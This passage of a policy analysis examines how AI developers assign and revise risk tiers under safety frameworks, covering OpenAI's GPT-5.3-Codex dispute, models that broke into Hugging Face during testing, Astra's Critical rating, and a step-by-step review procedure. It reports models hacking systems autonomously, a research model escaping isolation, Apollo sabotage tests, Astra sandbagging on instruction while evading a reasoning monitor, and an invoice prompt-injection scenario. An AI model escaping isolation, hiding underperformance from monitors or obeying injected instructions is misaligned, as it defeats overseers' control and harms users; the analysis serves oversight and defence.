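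The critics have the better case on the text, though OpenAI's reading is possible. Safeguards exist to reduce a risk, and the framework describes this risk as needing both abilities. The requirement for a report also appears under the heading of long-range autonomy, so a reader could take it to cover only models with that ability. But the framework lists arguments that such a report may contain, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If OpenAI expected to make that argument in the report, it is odd to treat it as a reason for not writing one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

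OpenAI's interpretation matters for other models too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that cybersecurity is the only area in which the High tier itself triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under OpenAI's interpretation, a model rated High would need those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy was thin. The company admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for the ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands, and on the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Other passages in the same system card suggest that the model had it. After a series of simulated attacks, OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found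 the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

Some evidence also supported OpenAI's position. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of attacks that required planning over many stages and recovering from setbacks, and the model solved none of them.

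With results this mixed, OpenAI could not have ruled out long-range autonomy with much confidence. It had put the model in the High tier because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but it treated the lack of proof of long-range autonomy as a reason to leave the safeguards off. The framework doesn't explain why a developer should be cautious about one ability and not the other when the danger comes from the combination.

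OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, though only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a report on safeguards for internal deployment. Since OpenAI didn't claim to have met the requirement, the dispute is mostly about whether it applied.

Apollo Research's results make the gap more worrying. In exercises where Apollo told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another AI system, the model's best score in ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived people covertly, and the exercises were short and didn't test whether it could avoid detection. But Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, and OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy.

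The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That seems right, because OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it, so nobody outside the company could object in time. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies write the rules they have to follow.

California's attorney general is not known to have ruled on the matter. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A similar complaint might now be harder to bring. When OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond its legal duties. OpenAI could argue that a missing safeguard was one of those voluntary practices.

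### The tier of the models that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, but the main one was a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. Critics soon asked whether the prototype belonged in the Critical tier, which would have required OpenAI to halt development.

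Nolan (2026) collected their arguments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the prototype had met the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston said that on a plain reading it had, because the models worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

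Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. A model can reach Critical by producing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the exploits in this attack met that standard. OpenAI might expect a model to show it can also find the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

There was evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability before the break-in. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an evaluation by Irregular in which Sol found several zero-day vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular thought some of them could significantly affect security. AISI had also found that Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network. Epoch AI concluded that nobody should have been surprised that leading models could carry out such an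 attack with their safeguards off. The evidence supports that conclusion, though Epoch AI didn't argue that Sol was Critical.

OpenAI (2026) described the models' cyber capabilities as "state-of-the-art" in its first statement on the incident. The table compares what was known with each part of the Critical definition. A model meets the definition if it satisfies all the parts about unknown flaws or all the parts about new attacks.

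| Part of the definition | Evidence that the models met it | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws: exploits "of all severity levels" | The attack used at least three, by Epoch AI's count | The definition does not list the levels |
| Unknown flaws: in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The flaws were in systems at two companies, and Sol had found others in Irregular's tests | Two companies may not be "many", and their systems may not be "critical" |
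| Unknown flaws: "without human intervention" | The models worked for days without direction | Very little |
| New attacks: "novel strategies" against hardened targets, from start to finish | OpenAI wrote that models can find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems | A new path may not be a new strategy, and the targets may not have been hardened |
| New attacks: "given only a high level desired goal" | The models chose Hugging Face as a target themselves | The test had prompted them to attempt advanced exploits |

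The case that the prototype met the definition's wording on new attacks is stronger, partly because OpenAI's own account supports it. It still isn't conclusive, since OpenAI has never defined a hardened target. Under a precautionary rule, though, the burden of proof would fall on OpenAI rather than its critics, and it is hard to see how the company could have ruled out a Critical rating after the break-in.

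OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the tier. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee after the review, under the Preparedness Framework. It had already deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

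On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It didn't explain in that statement why Sol's results were enough to rule out Critical, and it didn't name the prototype. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it cannot have given the prototype that tier before then. OpenAI didn't say in either statement which tier, if any, it had given the prototype.

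Perhaps the explanation is innocent and OpenAI has not rated the prototype yet, since it attacked Hugging Face in the middle of a test of its cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework requires a full set of tests before deployment, and lets the company choose an earlier point if it expects severe risk during development. But the Critical requirements apply during development, so a model can come under the strictest rules before the framework obliges anyone to check whether they apply. This fault in the framework would exist even at a company acting in good faith.

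Since OpenAI had shut the prototype down, a Critical rating would have changed little about how the company handled it. But outsiders would have learned how OpenAI interprets words such as "many" and "hardened", and could have compared its later decisions with this one.

Johnston's second question was about the safeguards required at High. In February OpenAI had excused their absence by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July attack had worked independently for days, so he asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI said it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full cyber abilities. It could also argue that a test is not the "large-scale internal deployment" the framework mentions. That may be a fair reading, but it would mean that the requirement doesn't cover a test in which OpenAI prompts its models to attack computer systems.

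The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, not including California, wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records on the attack, the prototype and any earlier intrusions by its models. They also demanded that it stop prompting models to attempt advanced exploits in internal tests until it could show it could do so safely. The letter didn't mention the tier. Stopping these tests for long would make a wrong tier harder to detect, because the tests are one of the main ways a developer learns what its models can do. Moving them to a properly sealed environment would address the officials' concern without that drawback.

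### Promises and rules that changed

A developer can also keep a model's tier and change what the tier means or requires. In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic guarded against this by defining levels 2 and 3 of its safety scale and promising to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Writing the next definition early prevents a company from seeing what its latest model can do and then setting the threshold just above that.

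By the time Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic's policy at the time didn't publicly define ASL-4, although the company said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024, the company had redefined its levels as sets of safeguards, which it didn't have to define in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

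Both accounts are partly right. Anthropic had written down the thresholds, so it could not move them without leaving a record. But the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level. The new policy didn't describe these in detail, which makes it easier to declare that a threshold hasn't been crossed.

Anthropic also disputed that it could change its promises at will. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete found that Anthropic had disclosed dropping the promise only in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, not in the main text of that page. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy replaced the fixed levels.

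Critics of OpenAI's 2025 revision objected instead to the rule that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Fortune quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Other specialists praised the revision for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly glad to see an update but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

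Tegmark and Marcus gave little weight to the rule's conditions, which at least prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards quietly. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival isn't very demanding, since almost any safeguard would meet it if the rival had none. In that case, the main limit would be OpenAI's own judgement of whether it was meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. The timing of two later changes fits her description, whatever the companies' motives. OpenAI narrowed its misalignment requirement when one of its models first reached High in cybersecurity, and Anthropic revised its upper weapons threshold about two weeks before it released Mythos 5.

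OpenAI's expectation that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical also seems not to have come true. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, most of which Axios dates back to 2023, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical. No rewritten framework appears to have been published since then, although in November OpenAI described some new safety reviews. (The "rulebook" that OpenAI rewrote in October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, was its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and doesn't set risk tiers.)

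OpenAI stated an expectation rather than a promise, and it published an account of Astra's safeguards with the rating. But an account written for one model is a poor substitute for a standard set in advance, because a company can describe whatever safeguards it already has and call them sufficient.

OpenAI and the Financial Times also disagree about who at the company now does this work. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The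 Financial Times didn't withdraw its story.

The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Under this arrangement, specialists may notice a new ability sooner than a central team would. However, dangers that involve two areas, such as a model that combines hacking skill with long-range autonomy, could be easier to miss. Nothing published so far shows which effect is larger.

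### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that these disputes reflect a general weakness in safety frameworks rather than unusual carelessness at two companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed serious risks for decades. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

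Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitments among the twelve developers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
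| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes the roles most likely to catch a wrong tier. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. These practices are well understood and don't depend on advances in AI research, so companies have little excuse for leaving them out.

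Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept its commitments. They add that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53. Two months later, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on this kind of uncertainty.

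The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without clear justification. When companies don't publish a list of changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. That criticism is fair in the case of the dropped promise about ASL-4, which Anthropic did list, but in a place where few people would look.

The percentages need some caution because the researchers scored what companies wrote, not what they did, and looked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. A company could improve its score by adding promises that it later ignored, and a careful company with a short document would score badly. The researchers also acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. Standards from nuclear power may be too demanding for such a young field, as the researchers partly accept. The comparison with the best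 current practice avoids that problem, because it measures companies only against what their competitors have already promised.

### Tiers that developers raised themselves

The strongest evidence in the companies' favour is that they have repeatedly chosen a higher tier when they could have defended a lower one. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent, later with Astra, and even with the disputed GPT-5.3-Codex.

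OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex three kinds of cyber test and set a threshold for each. The model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of professional hacking puzzles, and was slightly more reliable at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). It improved clearly only in simulated attacks on networks, where it completed 80% of the scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53% for its predecessor. This made it the first OpenAI model to pass all three thresholds.

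OpenAI wrote that passing all three tests was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a real target. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on network attacks, slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and about the same at avoiding detection. OpenAI could have cited the simulation's limits or these mixed results to keep the model below High, but it raised the tier and added monitoring and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions.

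The decision also exposed OpenAI to the Midas Project's complaint. If OpenAI had rated the model below High, the misalignment requirement would not have applied under any reading. Critics have good reason to hold companies to the duties that come with a tier, but a company could learn from this case that a cautious rating invites legal trouble. Regulators can reduce the incentive to choose a lower tier by examining low ratings too.

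In each of these voluntary decisions, the company was rating a new model and had some choice over when to release it, which limits what the decisions prove. Raising the tier of a model already in use is harder, because customers depend on it and the company has to admit a mistake. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted its research and shut down the prototype, but it kept Sol at High. That may have been the correct tier for Sol, since the prototype was more capable. Even so, the incident didn't lead OpenAI to announce a higher tier for either model.

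Anthropic has come closer to correcting an old rating. After discovering that its biological filters had been off for contractors, it raised its rating of the February risk. But that correction concerned remaining risk rather than a capability tier, and it came months too late to affect how Anthropic protected those models at the time.

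## What an organisation should do when the tier and the evidence disagree

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is the most fully documented public case of a developer changing a model's tier. The company announced its doubts before it had resolved them, so outsiders can follow the decision almost week by week. Other organisations could copy several of OpenAI's steps, and should add a few that it left out.

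### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it told the public the next day. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet put Astra in the Critical tier. The company tightened its controls anyway. It began restricting the model's access to networks and tools, added encryption for its files, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Automated monitors also checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools.

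After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It then continued with smaller runs but held back a large one, meant for future versions of Astra, while it set stricter requirements for the systems used for such training. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI moved Astra to the Critical tier, and on 3 September it began releasing the model, with the most advanced cyber abilities available only to vetted defenders. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a software exploit, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%.

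### What the tests found

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI didn't fully trust the result, because Astra might have seen details of these old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

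OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that the software's makers did not know about. It could not have memorised those two, so they are better evidence than the perfect score.

OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and told it to break into both. They could supervise but not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They told Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

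Tests by Irregular, an outside company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical definition refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have cited these failures to keep Astra at High. It was right not to, because its own experts had watched Astra break into two hardened systems, and failures on other targets don't change that.

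### Whether OpenAI met its own condition

Under OpenAI's framework, the halt at Critical ends once the company has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. The system card refers to an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The company may therefore have met the condition in private.

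OpenAI did not visibly meet this requirement. Its August and September announcements listed many controls but didn't define how strong they had to be to reach a Critical standard, or report when anyone had approved such a standard for development as well as release. OpenAI also restarted the large training run four days before announcing the tier that triggers the halt. It could reply that the halt didn't apply until that announcement. The framework does require extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and the company applied some.

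On 29 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. A month later it released a cheaper Critical model, Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. The article still cites the April 2025 framework, with its halt condition. Astra's safeguards seem to have become the working standard, but OpenAI has not said publicly what a safeguard must achieve to meet it.

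The controls also had at least one gap. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a misconfigured network service to get around its isolation and reach part of the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A written standard would have let outsiders judge whether OpenAI had missed its own target or set it too low, though it might not have prevented the breach.

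### A procedure in eight steps

The table combines OpenAI's practice with industry guidance and adds recommendations where both leave something out. The steps are for an organisation that develops models, though most also suit one that buys them.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the conflict | Testing team | The result, the exact set-up and the reasons for the current tier | Staff explain away an awkward result | OpenAI documents test results; a separate record of the conflict is a recommendation |
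| 2. Apply interim safeguards | Security team | A credible result, even without proof | The model does harm while testing continues | OpenAI's practice with Astra |
| 3. Limit access | Product and security teams | A list of who can reach the risky abilities | A doubtful model spreads to more users | OpenAI's practice with Astra |
| 4. Retest | Staff who did not build the model, and outsiders | New tasks, strong elicitation and a version that does not refuse | Leaked answers or one team's blind spot decide the tier | OpenAI's practice and industry guidance |
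| 5. Decide by a set date | A named executive, with an objector from outside the product team | All the test reports and any written objections | Delay or sales pressure keeps a wrong tier in place | Review by an advisory group is OpenAI's practice; the deadline and the objector's powers are recommendations |
| 6. State the reasons | The executive who decided | How each part of the threshold compares with the results | The company reinterprets the rule later | OpenAI does this in part |
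| 7. Tell users and authorities | Legal and customer teams | What has changed and who it affects | Customers rely on an outdated tier | OpenAI's practice in part |
| 8. Set the next review | The person responsible for the tier | A date and a list of triggers | A temporary tier becomes permanent | Triggers are OpenAI's practice; a fixed date for every tier is a recommendation |

The record in step 1 should be short and written before anyone settles on an explanation. A tester might write that a model rated below High completed eight of ten network attacks, and note the version, tools and computing budget. The tester would then list the possible causes, such as leaked answers, better software or a real gain in ability. The tester should also write down which further result would change the tier. Otherwise, people could too easily decide after the retest that the result was never important.

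Interim safeguards have to match the way harm could happen. Refusals and identity checks help against a malicious user, but they do nothing about a model that escapes during training. For that, the organisation needs isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the model quickly.

Under the rules it described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to check the most serious alerts, so a dangerous activity could continue for about an hour. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is valuable, but most of the delay comes before anyone gives the order. An organisation should rehearse the whole sequence, from first alert to full stop.

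The organisation should also test the isolation of its own systems by trying to break it. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. This is a good test but needs close supervision, because the July break-in also began in a test.

The Frontier Model Forum describes increasingly demanding assessments that a developer can use for the retest. Testers can compare the new model with an older one, then check whether it removes a specific obstacle that experts think holds attackers back, and finally simulate a large part of an attack. Each assessment costs more than the last and gives more direct evidence. A developer that is already unsure about the tier should move to a more demanding one, because repeating a comparison that raised doubts adds little.

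Outside testers need enough time for this. AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra, but could not complete its tests of Astra on long tasks with tools. In November OpenAI gave four outside evaluators deeper access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for instance, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Evaluators who already have access when a dispute over a tier begins won't lose the first weeks negotiating it.

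OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to Critical, and had not announced a deadline. Other organisations should set a deadline and apply the higher tier automatically if they miss it, so that nobody gains by stalling. The executive can use a decision rule to weigh how bad each mistake would be, but should write down the assumptions.

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and to make clear who is accountable for the decision. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about a breach of its framework and request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. These protections are useful but don't guarantee that anyone will challenge a particular decision. A named objector should have the right to take a disagreement to the board before release, and the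 company should keep the objection on file even if the board rejects it.

OpenAI's reasons for the Critical tier are more detailed than most, but incomplete. The company summarised Astra's ability in words close to one of the two definitions of Critical, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It did not explain how many systems count as "many", or how Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets affected the decision. Those explanations would have helped outsiders predict how OpenAI will rate the next model. A safety case could include them alongside the argument about safeguards.

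The system card has a dated log of corrections, which is worth copying. On 9 September, for example, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra will behave reliably in other settings. If a company corrects its evidence after announcing a tier, the person responsible should also record whether the tier still stands.

Telling people early is risky because public doubt about a model can attract attackers and alarm customers. OpenAI showed in its 7 August announcement that a company can describe the doubt and the interim controls without revealing how to misuse the model. Customers mainly need to know which tasks may stop working and which safeguards have changed. Authorities need enough detail to ask questions, and a company should assume that they will eventually see its records. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general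 said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

### Lowering a tier

An organisation can follow the same steps when a tier looks too high, but it should keep the existing safeguards in place until it decides whether to lower the tier, because some of the harm from removing them too early can't be undone.

OpenAI's biology rating for Astra shows how hard it can be to find good evidence for lowering a tier. The company treats the model as High as a precaution and writes that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests. On one of them, which tested practical laboratory knowledge, it answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold, but it refused many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%.

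This adjustment is a sensible way to avoid rating Astra too low, but it can't show whether the tier is too high, because nobody knows how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered. To find out, OpenAI would need to give the same questions to a version that doesn't refuse, as it did in its biology tests for the Critical tier. If that version also scored about 63%, the company would have reason to doubt this part of the evidence. OpenAI is also considering dropping two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may now be too easy for models.

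A low score is less reassuring if the model could be hiding what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would deceive testers without being told to. But a developer that wants to lower a tier because of poor scores still has to account for the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's framework suggests finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

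A reasonable standard for lowering a tier, which is a recommendation rather than established practice, would require all of the following:

- A version that doesn't refuse fails new, unpublished tasks, with good tools and a generous computing budget.
- A second team, preferably from outside the company, gets the same result.
- The developer can explain why the evidence for the higher tier was misleading or no longer applies.
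- For biology, a trial with people is large enough to detect the amount of uplift that would matter.

Before running the tests, the developer should publish what results would qualify the model for a lower tier. The lower tier should cover only the tested version, so that a stronger successor doesn't inherit it. The developer could then relax the safeguards in stages, starting with vetted users, and keep monitoring so that it can restore them quickly.

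The best-known precautionary tiers have stayed in place. OpenAI first applied its High biology rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and was still applying it to Astra 14 months later. Some developer may nevertheless have lowered a tier, especially as a company could do so for an internal model without announcing it. OpenAI's removal of its "medium" level in 2025 isn't an example, because the company changed its categories without finding that any model was less capable.

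Developers more often relax access while the tier stays the same. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and gave it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to every customer in its programme for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Relaxing access can remove much of the burden of a high tier without anyone having to prove that the model is harmless.

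### Organisations that use somebody else's model

A hospital or a retailer needs to know which model it is using, what that model can reach inside its systems, and which of the supplier's safeguards protect it. The supplier's tier helps with the first of these but can't settle the other two. For example, a model rated Critical that is only allowed to sort text may be safer in use than a weaker one with access to the payroll. The organisation doesn't need to test whether a model could break into a hardened browser, and usually can't.

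Suppose a wholesaler has approved an application that reads invoices and enters the details into its accounting software, and classed it as low-risk because a clerk checks every payment. The application runs on GPT-5.6 Terra, and its supplier announces that it will switch to GPT-6.1 Terra in three weeks. This is realistic, since OpenAI gives invoice entry as an example of work for the new model and charges half as much for it. Help Net Security describes the new model as one that operates desktop software. The new model is also in the Critical tier for cybersecurity. The older model can't have been in that tier, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

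The application's purpose hasn't changed, and the upgrade may well make it more accurate. On OpenAI's own set of prompts designed to cause mistakes, the error rate at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6% to 16.7%. But the wholesaler approved the application on the assumption that the model could do less damage if something went wrong, so it should reassess the application because of the switch.

The main danger is prompt injection, in which a criminal might hide instructions in an invoice, such as tiny print telling the model to change a supplier's bank details. OpenAI says the new Terra held up well in tests of such attacks. For Astra, it reports that the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If Terra improved by the same amount, which is only an assumption, the share of attacks that succeed would fall from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the old rate. The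 upgrade would then reduce the expected damage unless a hijacked new model could do more than about 18 times as much harm as a hijacked old one.

Whether a factor of 18 is plausible depends mostly on how much access the wholesaler gives the model. A model that can only create draft entries in one program has little opportunity to use its hacking ability. The factor is quite plausible if the model runs on a computer with a web browser, stored passwords and a connection to the company's other systems. The wholesaler should therefore remove any access that invoice entry doesn't need before it tests the new model.

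Monitoring also depends on which interface the supplier uses. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for unauthorised actions doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of the interfaces available to developers. In some configurations of another, the Responses API, the system can send an alert but can't pause the task automatically. Terra keeps Astra's protections, so it may have the same gaps, and the wholesaler should ask its supplier which interface the application uses and who receives the alerts. When the monitor does stop a task through the API, the task can't resume, so staff need a way to find and finish half-entered invoices.

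The wholesaler could then follow a short version of the eight steps. Its IT manager records the change and asks the supplier to keep the old model until the review is finished. Staff run 500 past invoices through the new model to measure errors, and plant hidden instructions in another 60 invoices. If none of the 60 attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence, so the clerk must keep checking payments. The head of finance decides before the three weeks are up, and the security manager can object. If the model has no unnecessary access and passes both tests, the application can remain low-risk even though the model is Critical. If the supplier won't disclose the interface or limit the access, the wholesaler should refuse the upgrade or temporarily enter invoices another way.

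Other organisations could use these triggers, all of them recommendations:

| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or substantially updates the model | Accuracy, resistance to hidden instructions, and the damage the model could do with its current access |
| The supplier raises the model's tier | Whether the new evidence concerns an ability the application exposes |
| The supplier lowers the tier or relaxes safeguards | Whether the organisation was relying on a protection that will disappear |
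| The application gains tools, data or permissions | Everything the model could now reach |
| The supplier changes the interface or the reasoning setting | Monitoring coverage and error rates |
| Staff start using the application for a new purpose | Whether the original approval covers that purpose |
| An incident affects the model or a similar application | Whether the same failure could happen here |
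| The review date arrives | Whether small changes have added up |

The reasoning setting belongs in the table because it can matter as much as a new model. In OpenAI's tests, the new Terra's error rate was 16.7% at low effort and 4.3% at maximum effort, so a supplier that quietly switched to the cheaper low-effort setting could make almost four times as many mistakes on difficult inputs. Contracts should require suppliers to announce such changes in advance. Many customers won't have the bargaining power to insist on this, but they can rerun a small fixed set of test cases every week and investigate when the results shift.
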